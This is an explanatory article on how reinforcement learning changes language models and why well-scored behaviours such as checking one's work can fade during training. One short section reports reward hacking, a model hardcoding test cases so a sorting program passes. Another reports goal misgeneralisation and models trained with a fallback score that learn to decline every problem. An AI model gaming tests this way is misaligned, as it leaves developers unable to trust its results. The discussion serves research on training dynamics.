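# Why a highly scored behaviour may not survive training

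## How a score becomes a change in a model

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers of large language models use it to teach mathematics, programming, tool use and general conduct. Behaviour that scores well often becomes more common and stays that way. But a behaviour can earn top scores throughout training and still become rarer, appear only on tasks like those in the training set, or vanish when developers later train the model on something else. These outcomes have several causes, most of which can operate even when the scores are accurate.

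Suppose a language model is being trained on arithmetic word problems. At first, it checks its working before answering in about a quarter of its attempts, and all of those attempts get full marks. After a few hundred rounds of training, its accuracy has risen, but it checks its working in only one attempt in twenty. The grader scored only the final answer, so it did not penalise checking.

*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) reports a similar case in an agent that answers questions about spatial relations in images and can call visual tools while it reasons. During training on 1,200 such questions, its accuracy on a validation benchmark rose to 59.2%, while its rate of tool use fell from around 20% to near 2% within 80 training steps. Tool use collapsed similarly in a repeat on 6,000 questions from another dataset, so the small size of the first dataset is an unlikely explanation.

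Checking does not always decline, however. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a run in which a small open model, Qwen3-4B-Base, was rewarded only for correct answers and correct formatting. Words associated with checking became more frequent both before the right answer first appeared in the model's reasoning and afterwards, when checking is mostly redundant. In *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), verification rose from 5.3% to 8.1% of reasoning steps during training. According to *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (2025), the habits that training amplifies or suppresses probably depend heavily on the task, which could plausibly explain these mixed results. In its experiments on a number puzzle called Countdown, backtracking and verification mattered most.

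Frequency is also a crude measure of checking, because it doesn't show how often the checker passes wrong work or rejects right work. In the very small models studied in *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning* (2025), reinforcement learning tended to reduce one of these errors where it had been common, while increasing the other.

### The parts of a training run

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each point it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. A model viewed as a set of probabilities over what it might do in each situation is called a *policy*. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task, including any reasoning the model writes out before its answer. A *trait* is a recurring property of rollouts whose rate can be measured, such as checking one's work. The rate of checking is the combined probability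 of a vast number of possible rollouts that include a check, and is not stored as a single number inside the policy. It changes when the probabilities of those rollouts change.

The *proxy score* is the number used to rate a rollout during training. It stands in for the *ground-truth reward*, the rating the rollout would get if the developers' real aim could be measured exactly. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) points out that developers can rarely specify the ground truth, even in fields where answers look easy to check. Graders for mathematics usually ignore the intermediate steps and sometimes misread the answer, and the unit tests used to score a program cover only some of the inputs it might receive. For qualities such as helpfulness, developers commonly use a reward model, a second model that learns from people's comparisons to predict which of two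 answers they would prefer. Training with such a model is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A raw score means little unless it is compared with what the policy usually scores. The *advantage* of a rollout is its score minus the policy's current average score on the same task. If a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one 0, a right answer has an advantage of 0 on a problem the policy always solves and 0.9 on a problem it solves one time in ten.

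### One training step

Most reinforcement learning for language models uses *policy-gradient* methods, which make sampled outputs with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. One popular method is group-relative training, or GRPO, which the company DeepSeek introduced for mathematical reasoning. Its steps are easy to follow on the arithmetic model.

The algorithm first samples several rollouts of the same problem from the current policy. Suppose it samples eight, and two of them contain a check. A grader then scores each final answer. Both rollouts with a check are right, and so are five of the six without one, so seven score 1 and one scores 0.

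GRPO then compares each score with the group's average of 0.875, which gives each correct rollout an advantage of 0.125 and the wrong one an advantage of −0.875. Standard GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores, a measure of their spread, which turns these figures into about 0.38 and −2.65. The two checked rollouts have the same advantage as the five correct ones without a check. The only evidence for checking in this group is the single failure among the unchecked rollouts. If that rollout had also been correct, every advantage would have been zero and the problem would have contributed nothing to the update. Such groups become more common as accuracy rises. Some checks also make no difference to the score at any stage. *Self-Verification Dilemma* (2026) cites earlier work showing that verification steps after a candidate final answer rarely change it.

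For every token in every rollout, the algorithm works out which small adjustment to the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, would make that token more likely. It then multiplies the adjustment by the token's advantage. A positive advantage raises the token's probability and a negative one lowers it, though the size of the change also depends on how likely the output already was. GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage, as Nathan Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The line in which the model caught an arithmetic slip therefore gets as much credit as the line in which it restated the question. An older method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses an additional model to estimate the expected score at each token. This lets credit vary along the rollout, but the additional model takes up memory and must also be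 trained.

Finally, the algorithm adds up these adjustments over many problems and applies the sum to the weights. The same weights serve every task, so an update computed from arithmetic problems also shifts the probabilities of unsampled rollouts on problems that were not used in the update. Some of those shifts may work against a behaviour that the same update makes more likely elsewhere. The trainer then samples new rollouts from the changed policy and repeats the process. The score only sets the direction and size of the update. In an ordinary run the model does not receive it as an input, which matters for what motives training produces.

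A behaviour is *reinforced* when an update makes it more likely. A training run consists of hundreds or thousands of updates, so a behaviour that some of them reinforce can still be less common at the end of the run than at the start.

### Penalties, imitation and preference pairs

Many runs subtract from the score a penalty for departing from the starting model. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which grows as the trained model's probabilities drift from those of a frozen copy of the starting model, and a coefficient, β, sets how heavily it counts. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point and leaves the algorithm less freedom to raise the score. The penalty slows the loss of a good habit that the starting model already had, but it equally slows the growth of one that the starting model lacked. Lambert observes that the penalty has become less common as developers have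 moved towards training on tasks with checkable answers, and that many such runs leave it out.

Developers can also turn scores into changes through rejection sampling. They draw many outputs, keep the ones that score best, and train the model to imitate them, using the same loss function as instruction tuning, the ordinary method of teaching by example. Poor outputs are left out of the data, whereas a policy-gradient step would lower their probability. Imitation can also fail to preserve a behaviour. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes models that learned from examples in which a corrected second answer followed a flawed first one. The models became better at the first answer, then made only minor edits, or none, in the second. They had learned mainly to give good answers rather than to correct flawed ones.

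Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses neither a reward model nor repeated sampling. It trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, where somebody preferred one answer to the other. Lambert explains that the loss function measures how far each answer's probability has shifted relative to a reference model, and that the loss falls as the preferred answer's shift increases relative to the rejected one's. DPO therefore widens the gap between these shifts but sets no target for how likely the preferred answer should be.

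### The stages of training and three senses of "retained"

Reinforcement learning comes after other training and often before more of it. Pre-training on a large body of web text produces a base model, which can continue a document but is not yet very useful as an assistant. Supervised fine-tuning then trains the model to imitate worked examples. In InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI system whose recipe became standard, this stage used around 10,000 examples, and a reward model and reinforcement learning followed.

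Later training recipes have more stages. DeepSeek's R1 model, from January 2025, was first fine-tuned on filtered reasoning samples and then trained with large-scale reinforcement learning on reasoning problems. DeepSeek next fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples, largely generated by the model from the previous stage, and then ran another round of reinforcement learning on a wider mix of tasks. Lambert reports that in 2026 several developers train separate specialist models for different domains, then train a single student model to take over all their skills. Getting reinforcement learning right matters more as its budget grows. Lambert (2026), in *From Classical RL to Frontier LLMs*, reproduces a SemiAnalysis estimate that post-training, including reinforcement learning, went from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026.

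With so many stages, the claim that a model "retained" a behaviour can mean three different things:

- *On the training tasks*: the model shows the behaviour more often, at the end of the run, on the kind of problem it practised. For the arithmetic model, this means more checking on word problems.
- *In new situations*: the behaviour carries over to tasks outside the training set, so that the model also checks its work when it fills in a tax return or debugs a program.
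- *After later training*: the behaviour is still there once the developers have trained the model on something else, such as giving shorter answers.

A model that learns a behaviour may not apply it to every task or keep it through later training. For example, it might check every word problem but no programs, or check everything until a later stage that favours brevity removes the habit. Losing a behaviour is not always a failure of training, since an agent that has become accurate without its tools may have little need of them on the tasks it practised. Its accuracy on those tasks does not show whether it will need the tools on harder ones.

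### Where the connection can break

Between a high score and a behaviour that lasts, there are at least eight places where things can go wrong.

- The update can favour a common response with a middling score over a rarer response with a better one.
- A behaviour that the model almost never produces gives the algorithm hardly any rollouts to reinforce.
- A score can rank outputs accurately and still train badly, because its effect depends on which outputs the current policy tends to produce.
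- The update can strengthen something that merely accompanied the behaviour that earned the score.
- Reinforcing rollouts that show a trait may do little to make later rollouts show it, a problem of weak *transmission*.
- The model can learn to pursue a goal that matched the intended one only in training, which researchers call *goal misgeneralisation*.
- Different motives can produce the same well-scored actions in training and different actions once the circumstances change.
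- Later training can weaken or overwrite what earlier training established.

Several of these pressures can act in the same run, and a falling curve like the image agent's does not show which ones are at work. *Diversity Over Frequency* proposes that the agent's collapse came from an asymmetry in what the optimisation favours. It presents evidence that GRPO's known answer-length bias cannot be the whole explanation, but does not claim to have established the cause. Measurement of these pressures is recent. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, by the AI safety organisation Apollo Research and collaborators at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduced a mathematical framework for it in December 2026.

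### How this differs from reward hacking

*Reward hacking* means getting a high proxy score in a way the developers did not want. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* lists hardcoding test cases among the things that current models routinely do. Suppose a developer asks for a program that sorts any list and scores it with five tests. A model writes a program that recognises the five test lists and prints the expected results. The program gets a perfect proxy score but cannot sort any other list. If training then makes such programs more common, it has retained high-scoring behaviour as designed. The fault lies in the score, and better tests would help to fix it.

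*Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) uses a well-known agent that learned to play a simple video game as an example of right outputs for the wrong reasons. The agent got its reward for collecting a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right. The designers wanted it to collect the coin, so every score was correct, and a perfect grader would have given the same ones. The behaviour was still lost in the second sense above, because an agent that runs to the right has no reason to turn around for a coin on the left. Levels with the coin in other places might have changed this, but better scoring of the same levels would have changed nothing.

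The arithmetic model is harder to classify because the classification depends on what its developers wanted. If they wanted only correct answers to problems of this kind, the score was right and the model lost a habit it didn't need. If they wanted sound working, a grader that checked only the last line missed part of the aim. *Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) shows how much this can matter for a model trained over five rounds on its own solutions to grade-school problems. When the solutions were filtered only for correct answers, the model's score on a different mathematics test rose from 45.5% to 46.2%, and the share of its correct solutions that also passed a set of checks on the reasoning stayed flat or drifted down. When the filter included those checks, that share rose and the score on the other test reached 51.2%.

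## Why the highest-scored response can lose ground

Policy-gradient training can make the best response to a problem rarer, in some cases for thousands of updates, even if every score is exactly right, training involves no sampling noise, and the policy already produces that response some of the time. This happens because the update multiplies a response's advantage by its current probability, so a common response with a small advantage can be reinforced more than a rare one with a large advantage.

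### One adjustable number per response

In the simplest case, there is one problem with a short list of possible responses, and the policy has one adjustable number, a *logit*, for each response. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Raising one logit therefore makes its response more likely and all the others less likely. Language models use the same function to assign probabilities to tokens, but their logits all depend on shared weights.

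Write π(y) for the probability of response y, r(y) for its score and V for the policy's average score, which is the sum of π(y)·r(y) over all responses. The policy gradient moves each logit in proportion to the effect that the logit has on V. A small increase in the logit of y adds probability to y at the rate π(y)·(1 − π(y)), and takes it from each other response z at the rate π(y)·π(z). Weighting these changes by the scores and adding them up gives a simple rule, which Mei, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods*, use as the basis of their analysis:

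rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

The term in brackets is the advantage, which compares a response's score with the policy's average score, V. The update makes any response that scores below V less likely, even if its score is high. For example, a response that scores 0.7 becomes more likely while the policy averages 0.5, but less likely once the policy averages 0.8.

Because of the other factor, π(y), each update barely raises the logit of a rare response, however good the response is. This factor comes from the softmax function, since changing the logit of a very unlikely response hardly alters the average score. It is present even when the algorithm computes the gradient exactly over every possible response, so missing rare responses during sampling is not the cause.

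### A worked example

For example, a model might give a poor response (probability 0.20, score 0.1), a mediocre one (probability 0.79, score 0.8) or the best one (probability 0.01, score 1.0). The average score is 0.20 × 0.1 + 0.79 × 0.8 + 0.01 × 1.0 = 0.662.

| Response | Probability | Score | Advantage | Change in logit | Change in probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 0.20 | 0.1 | −0.562 | −0.1124 | −0.0352 |
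| Mediocre | 0.79 | 0.8 | 0.138 | 0.1090 | 0.0358 |
| Best | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0.338 | 0.0034 | −0.0006 |

The changes are rates per unit of training time. The best response has more than twice the advantage of the mediocre one, but the mediocre one is 79 times as common, so the mediocre one's logit rises about 32 times as fast. A response's probability rises only if its logit rises faster than the probability-weighted average for all responses. Here that average is 0.0637, while the best response's logit rises by only 0.0034, so its probability falls by about 0.0006.

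This result depends on the poor response, which holds the average score, V, below 0.8 and so gives the mediocre response a positive advantage. Without it, V would lie between 0.8 and 1.0, the update would make the mediocre response less likely, and the best response could only become more likely. Mei and Osband (2026) call this process self-trapping in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*. Bad responses make a middling one look good by comparison, and the more the policy concentrates on it, the smaller the updates to other responses become.

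Mei and colleagues worked out when the decline ends for three responses. The best response stops losing ground once the ratio of its probability to the poor response's reaches (0.8 − 0.1) / (2 × (1.0 − 0.8)), or 1.75 with these scores. The ratio starts at 0.05. According to the equations, the best response's probability drops from 0.01 to about 0.0012 over some 1,200 units of time before it starts to rise, and it takes about 4,600 units to overtake the mediocre response. The formula also implies that the decline lasts longer as the mediocre response's score approaches the best one's.

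GRPO divides the advantages by their standard deviation, but the best response still loses ground. For a single problem, this division multiplies all the advantages by the same number, about 3.5 in this example, which only makes every change larger.

### The replicator equation

People often describe training as selection, in which behaviours that score above average spread. The standard mathematical form of that idea is the *replicator equation* from evolutionary game theory, which describes how the share of each type in a population changes with its fitness. It uses the same expression as the logit rule but applies it to the probability itself:

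rate of change of π(y) = π(y) · (r(y) − V)

Under this rule, every response that scores above average becomes more common. In the worked example, the policy gradient initially lowers the best response's probability by 0.0006 per unit of time, whereas this rule raises it by 0.0034, and the best response overtakes the mediocre one after about 22 units. The units of time are not strictly comparable between the two rules, but that does not affect whether the probability initially rises or falls.

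Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* that training would follow the replicator equation exactly if it used the *natural gradient*. This form of gradient ascent measures the size of a step by how much the policy's probabilities change rather than by how far its parameters move. Ordinary policy-gradient training does not use the natural gradient, so *Beyond Mode-Seeking RL* (2026), which uses the replicator equation to analyse how training concentrates a policy, calls the equation an idealised simplification chosen because it is easy to solve.

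The two rules also have different effects on ties. Under the replicator equation, the ratio between two responses with equal scores never changes. Barzdukas and colleagues proved that under the ordinary gradient, if several responses share the top score and some other response scores less, the more common top-scoring responses become steadily more likely relative to the rarer ones.

We can treat the arithmetic model that stopped checking its work as having three responses: a checked right answer with probability 0.25, an unchecked right answer with probability 0.55 and a wrong answer with probability 0.20. Both right answers score 1 and the wrong one scores 0. Under the replicator equation, the checked answer would climb to about 31% as the wrong one disappeared. Under the policy gradient, it stays near 25% for a short while and then declines, reaching 5% after about 600 units of time, when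 accuracy is above 99.9%. This shows that a habit can fade even when it scores as well as the alternative, merely because it started out less common. It does not establish why any particular model stops checking, because a real model has no single logit for checking.

### How long a mediocre response can hold training up

Earlier theoretical work had shown that a policy already concentrated on a suboptimal response takes a long time to leave it. Shang and colleagues studied how the policy comes to concentrate there, and proved that a mediocre response can delay training for arbitrarily long if the best response starts with a low enough probability.

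The theorem compares two training runs from the same starting policy, one using the true scores and the other using scores that differ only in giving the mediocre response the lowest mark. Let p be the initial probability of the best response. As p shrinks, the time needed to bring the average score close to the maximum grows at least as fast as p to the power −14/13 with the true scores, but no faster than p to the power −1 with the altered ones. In the run with true scores, the best response keeps losing probability until the mediocre one has almost all of it. The gradient is then close to zero, because its size shrinks with the probability left for the other responses.

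The assumptions are narrow. There is one problem, each response has its own independent logit, and the algorithm follows exact gradients in vanishingly small steps. One response is best, one is mediocre with a positive score, and all the others tie at zero or below. The combined starting probability of these poor responses must be between 5% and 10% of the mediocre response's score. The best response must start out very rare. With scores of 1, 0.8 and −1, the proof requires its starting probability to be less than about one in a million.

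The ratio between the two bounds also grows slowly. Making the best response a million times rarer only about triples it, even though the difference in time grows without limit. But the bounds seem to understate the effect. The worked example stalls even though its best and poor responses are both far too common to meet the theorem's assumptions. If the mediocre response there scored 0.1 instead of 0.8, the best response would become the most likely after roughly 70 units of time rather than 4,600.

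Shang and colleagues ran small simulations that match the theorem's setting, scoring the best response 1, the mediocre one 0.8 and the rest −1. The policy first moved nearly all its probability to the mediocre response and stalled there. When they rescored that response at −1, the best response's probability rose without this delay. The gap between the two runs widened as they lowered the best response's starting probability, and the trends were similar with sampled gradients instead of exact ones. Some scoring errors can therefore speed up training, which complicates the usual ways of judging a reward model.

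### Credit for partly correct answers

Developers can create mediocre responses by giving partial credit. For example, if a program must pass two tests, they might award half a point for passing one, so that the model has something to build on. The mediocre response may then be a program that passes only the easier test.

Shang and colleagues tested this by training a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, with GRPO. They added the same two constraints, such as starting with a verb, to every prompt in a dataset. One version of the training gave a response 0.5 for each constraint it met, and the other gave 1 for meeting both and 0 otherwise. When the model initially met one constraint much more often than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while all-or-nothing scoring could teach it both. When the model initially met the two about equally often, both schemes tended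 to work well.

Despite this result, partial credit sometimes works better than all-or-nothing scoring. In some of their runs where one constraint started out much easier, the model quickly learned both under partial credit, even though all-or-nothing scoring failed. Evidently, the initial probability of meeting a constraint isn't the only thing that affects how hard it is to learn. All-or-nothing scoring also requires the model to meet every constraint at least occasionally.

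A harsher example is training models to give up safely. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) score a success at 1, an error at 0 and a safe fallback, such as answering "I don't know", at some value c in between. The developers want this ordering, so the score contains no mistake. The advantage of the fallback is positive whenever c exceeds the share of the model's attempts that succeed. A model that succeeds in 30% of its attempts and gets 0.4 for falling back will therefore learn to fall back more often. That is the better choice at its current ability, but it then makes fewer attempts and has less chance of improving enough for an attempt to score higher on average than the fallback.

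Arora and colleagues first tried this on a maze in which a safe square is easy to reach and the goal, though always reachable, takes some skill. With c at 0.4, both GRPO and a related method, RLOO, trained the policy to go to the safe square every time within a few updates. They then varied c with RLOO and found useful behaviour only in a narrow range. At 0.1 the fallback almost disappeared, at 0.2 the policy kept some success but soon stopped improving, and at every value they tried from 0.3 upwards it ended up always falling back.

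The same thing happened with language models. A 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics problems with c at 0.4 ended up declining every problem in the training set. In the game Minesweeper, where the fallback is to avoid mines without finishing the board, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with c at 0.5 finished with no successes and no errors. These are small models, and Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or long tasks. Still, the collapse occurred in three quite different settings, which suggests that the trap is not limited to three-response models.

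### What the convergence guarantee promises

A serious objection is that the losses described above are temporary and that longer training would reverse them. With exact gradients and one logit per response, policy-gradient training provably reaches the best response eventually, from any starting point. Mei and colleagues showed that after t updates the shortfall in average score is at most a constant divided by t.

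The guarantee holds, but how soon it takes effect depends on the constant 1/c², where c now stands for the lowest probability that the best response ever has during training. In the worked example, c is about 0.0012 and the constant is nearly 700,000, so the bound guarantees no improvement until after millions of updates. The actual wait is much shorter, around 11,600 updates at the step size of 0.4 that Mei and colleagues used, but that is still far more than the hundreds or thousands in a typical language-model run. The attraction that Shang and colleagues analysed can push c arbitrarily close to zero.

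How quickly training reaches the best response depends heavily on the starting policy. Mei and colleagues compared two starting policies for responses that scored 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. When the best response started with a probability of 0.05 and the mediocre one with 0.01, the policy was close to the optimum after 100 updates. When those probabilities were swapped, the policy first moved towards the mediocre response and took more than 7,000 updates to escape it. If all responses start out equally likely, the best one never becomes less likely during training, but a language model starts reinforcement learning with strong preferences from its earlier training.

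The problem is worse for tasks that involve many successive decisions. *Global Convergence of Policy Gradient Methods in Reinforcement Learning, Games and Control* (2023), a survey, presents the guarantee alongside a hardness result by Li and colleagues, which shows that the number of updates can be enormous. The survey attributes the slowness to states where the best action has a probability close to zero. The guarantee also assumes that each response has its own logit. Shang and colleagues found that when responses share parameters, as they do in a language model, a mediocre response can sometimes keep the policy from ever reaching the best one.

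Real training estimates gradients from samples instead of computing them exactly, but it still converges in the simple setting. *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits* (2024) proves that with small enough steps the expected shortfall still shrinks in proportion to 1/t, although the method remains sensitive to its starting point and still hits plateaus. *Small steps no more* (2025) extends eventual convergence to learning rates of any size. A method that eventually converges can still lose a lot of score along the way. Lattimore (2026), in *A Lyapunov Analysis of Softmax Policy Gradient for Stochastic Bandits*, bounds this total loss, but the bound requires a learning rate that shrinks roughly with the square of the smallest gap between the best score and any other. The steps must therefore be tiny for the bound to hold when the mediocre response is nearly as good as the best.

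Sampling also adds a risk that exact gradients do not have. An update computed from a few rollouts can overshoot and leave the policy almost never sampling anything informative. In *Zero Collapse*, Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald (2026) observed this in simulated auctions, where a bid below a threshold wins nothing and scores zero. In one set of three runs, the policy improved substantially, then dropped to near-zero reward and stayed there for the rest of training. The simplest algorithm they used makes no update from a batch in which every score is zero. Winning bids were still possible, but they had become too rare for the policy to recover before training ended.

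### Updates that give rare responses more push

Several methods counter the trap by changing the update rather than the scores. One of the oldest is an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading out its probabilities. Mei and colleagues proved that it makes convergence exponentially fast in the exact setting. However, the policy no longer converges to the best response alone. With a moderate bonus (a coefficient of 0.1), the policy in the worked example would settle at about 88% for the best response and 12% for the mediocre one. The bonus has also not always helped in practice. Arora and colleagues found no benefit from it in their maze.

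Arora and colleagues' remedy is to train on logarithms of probabilities. Their objective replaces the average score with the logarithm of the probability of success, weighted by 1 − c, plus the logarithm of the probability of avoiding an error, weighted by c. The gradient of a logarithm divides by the probability, which cancels the factor that makes updates from rare responses small. With the same fallback score of 0.4, the model that had learned to decline every mathematics problem now solved 21% of them and declined 58%. The Minesweeper model won 77.4% of its games and hit a mine in 6.0%. The division also gives a rare success a very large weight, which makes the updates noisier, so they add a small constant to limit this.

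Mei and Osband instead scale down the contribution of a response that is both rare and worse than average. This reduces the effect of the poor responses that help keep the mediocre one likely, and the limiting form of the method removes that effect. In the exact setting, the time needed to escape then grows only with the logarithm of how unlikely the best response was at the start. They also constructed a case with shared parameters in which the method gets stuck. When they trained a small neural network to recognise digits, however, it still recovered from bad starts faster than the ordinary gradient.

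GRPO partly corrects for the small weight that the plain policy gradient gives to rare correct responses. *Target Policy Optimization* (Kaddour, 2026) calculates how much weight different methods put on a problem with one correct response of probability p. The plain policy gradient's weight shrinks with p, while GRPO's shrinks with the square root of p. At p = 0.1, the weights are 0.1 and 0.33 respectively. Kaddour's alternative calculates target probabilities for the sampled responses and then fits the policy to them, which gives a weight of 0.73. A small model trained with this method to reverse ten-token sequences, with a reward only for a perfect answer, made errors in 7.4% of sequences, compared with 50.4% under GRPO with the same number of rollouts. Neither method can reinforce a response that is never sampled.

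### When every rollout scores the same

A response that the policy always gives faces a different difficulty, which is that training stops reinforcing it. The algorithm learns from differences between scores. As the arithmetic example showed, a GRPO group adds nothing to the update if its rollouts are all right or all wrong. The same happens in the exact update if all the responses that the policy gives have the same score, because V then equals that score and no logit moves.

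A model that solves a problem 95% of the time will get all eight rollouts right in about 66% of groups of eight, and one that solves it 99% of the time will do so in about 92%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) found that 69% of 800 logged groups were uniform, meaning all right or all wrong, in one run on grade-school mathematics with groups of four. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) simulated training on 6,000 problems, each with its own one-logit policy, and the share of uniform groups rose towards 100% as the policies mastered the problems.

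Shortly before that point, training maintains a behaviour almost entirely by penalising failures, like the single wrong answer in the arithmetic model's group of eight. *The Easy, the Hard, and the Learnable* (2026) shows that as the success rate approaches 100%, GRPO gives correct rollouts an advantage close to zero and gives the few remaining wrong ones an increasingly large negative one. Once the errors stop, there are no penalties left to maintain the behaviour. The score then doesn't discourage checking, but it also wouldn't restore it if the model began to check less often.

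The highest-scored response can become less likely because the model uses the same weights for every problem, so updates from problems it still gets wrong also change its behaviour on those it has mastered. Qin, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Solve, Forgetting to Retain*, studied this in an 8-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. During GRPO training, validation accuracy levelled off after roughly 100 steps, while the number of problems that the model had once solved and now got wrong kept rising. When they reviewed training problems on which every rollout had been correct, the model gave a mixture of right and wrong answers in 269 of 1,275 reviews, about 21%.

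Part of that 21% may be chance. A problem that the model solves 97% of the time has about a 78% chance of being solved in all eight rollouts of a test, even if the model never fully mastered it. A controlled comparison by Qin and colleagues is better evidence. Starting from the same checkpoint, they brought mastered problems back into training immediately or after a delay of 5, 10, 20 or 40 steps. The longer the delay, the further retention fell below that of the problems reviewed immediately.

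This kind of slip partly corrects itself if the problem comes up again. Once the model starts making mistakes on it, scores within the group differ, so the advantages are no longer zero and the update again favours whatever separates the right answers from the wrong ones. But this happens only after performance has dropped, and only on problems still being used in training. DAPO, a variant of GRPO that replaces groups whose scores are all the same, makes better use of each batch but gives mastered problems no more support than before. Qin and colleagues scheduled regular reviews of mastered problems. These reviews made up about 2% of the training prompts and raised average accuracy on eight benchmarks to 64.06%, from 60.25% with GRPO alone.

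## Behaviours too rare to be reinforced

Training can directly reinforce a behaviour only if the model tries it in the sampled rollouts and at least one of those tries scores above the model's average on that problem. A behaviour that appears once in 100,000 rollouts may never meet this condition in an entire training run, however highly the grader would have scored it.

Sometimes the model cannot perform the behaviour. In *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, Prakash and Buvanesh (2025) gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model maps in which ten paths, each ten steps long, lead out from a centre, and asked for the route to a given endpoint. The model never found a correct route during training, so every score was zero and it learned nothing.

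In other cases the model can perform the behaviour but hardly ever does. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience*, Gou, Tu and colleagues (2026) built a game in which an agent presses three coloured buttons in turn. Only one of the 18 possible sequences scores. The model nearly always chose green-blue-red or red-blue-green. When green-blue-red was the winning sequence, the model's success rate rose from 60% to 100% within eight updates. When it was red-red-green, even groups of 256 rollouts contained no success, and the rate stayed at 0%. An agent that remembered its failures would have found the winning sequence in at most 18 tries.

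A model may also try a behaviour only where the behaviour fails. Suppose the arithmetic model checks its working only on problems that are too hard for it. Its checked attempts then score zero, and whenever an unchecked attempt at the same problem happens to be right, the update makes checking less likely. Checking might have improved the score on slightly easier problems, but the model never tries it there.

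A run of failures can't show which of these is true. A model that fails 256 times in a row could still have a true success rate as high as about 1.2%, at the 95% confidence level.

### The key and the hammer

Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, built a small world in which they could set how rare a behaviour was before reinforcement learning began. The player is in a room whose exit is blocked by, for example, a locked chest, with a key and a hammer beside it. Normally the key opens the chest four times in five and the hammer does nothing. In 5% of cases, however, the lock has changed, and the key never works but the hammer always does. When the key fails, the player sees the same result whether or not the lock has changed. Nine rules of this kind, each pairing an obstacle with its usual tool, served as tests, and 30 more filled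 out the world.

The ideal moment to switch tools follows from Bayes' rule. After k failures, the probability that the lock has changed is

0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2^k)

This gives a 21% probability of a changed lock after one failure, 57% after two and 87% after three. A player with one try left wins with the hammer with this probability, and with the key with 0.8 times the probability that the lock is normal. The hammer is therefore better once the probability of a changed lock exceeds 0.8/1.8, or about 44%, so an ideal player tries the key twice and then picks up the hammer.

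Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues wrote 9 million games and trained small language models on them from scratch, mostly with 10.7 million parameters. The scripted player in these games hedged by switching with a probability equal to its belief that the lock had changed. The models learned to do the same, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. GRPO, with a reward for leaving the room in time, then changed these figures to 10% and 77%. So when the models already tried the hammer fairly often, GRPO pushed them towards the better choice in both situations.

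The researchers then made the switch rare by replacing most of the games with games from a player who kept using the key until it had failed four times. They carried out 30 training runs at each of seven levels of rarity, with 102,400 attempts per run. When the games showed the switch in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 21 of 30 runs learned it. At about 1 in 116, 10 of 30 runs learned it. At 1 in 232 or rarer, none of the 90 runs did.

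In those 90 runs, the models failed to learn, and training also removed between a quarter and a half of the small probability they had given to the hammer. The key kept earning rewards in most games, so its probability rose and the hammer's fell. *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) derives a similar effect for GRPO in general. A correct response whose probability is far below one divided by the group size usually isn't sampled, and it loses probability as the sampled responses gain it.

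### Counting successful groups

Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that they could predict which runs would learn the switch by calculating D, the expected number of successful groups, before training. A group is successful if at least one of its attempts switches at the right time and wins. If each attempt does so with probability q, a group of N attempts is successful with probability 1 − (1 − q)^N. D is the sum of these probabilities over all the groups in a run.

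Suppose a run has 6,400 groups of 16 attempts, which is the standard budget of 102,400. If q is 0.001 on every problem, each group has a 1.59% chance of success, and D is about 102. If q is 0.0001, D is about 10. The curve that the researchers fitted to 400 runs is

probability of learning = 1 − exp(−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 × log₁₀ D))

The estimated probability that a run learns the behaviour is about 97% with 102 successful groups, 50% with about 35, and about 10% with 10. A tenfold drop in how often a behaviour succeeds can therefore take a run from almost certainly learning it to probably not learning it.

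The count also explains why larger groups did worse with the same total number of attempts. Nine of ten runs learned the most common switch with groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did with groups of 256. At that size, 102,400 attempts cover only 400 problems, and the lock has changed in about 20 of them. The run can therefore have only about 20 successful groups, however many attempts in each group use the hammer. More successes within a group add little beyond the first.

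The constants in the curve are specific to this world and training recipe. Across 910 runs with thirteen recipes, the number of successful groups always predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or problems, but the number of successful groups required changed with the recipe. A lower learning rate or a simpler optimiser made it two to three times as large. A strong KL penalty, or dividing advantages by their standard deviation as standard GRPO does, raised it by about half. Model size made no detectable difference between 1.3 million and 85 million parameters. A curve fitted to some of the recipes could not predict the results for learning rates lower than those used in the fit. The researchers also tried the game on OLMo-3-7B, an ordinary pre-trained language model, but it did not play whole games reliably enough for them to test the count.

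### All nine rules or none

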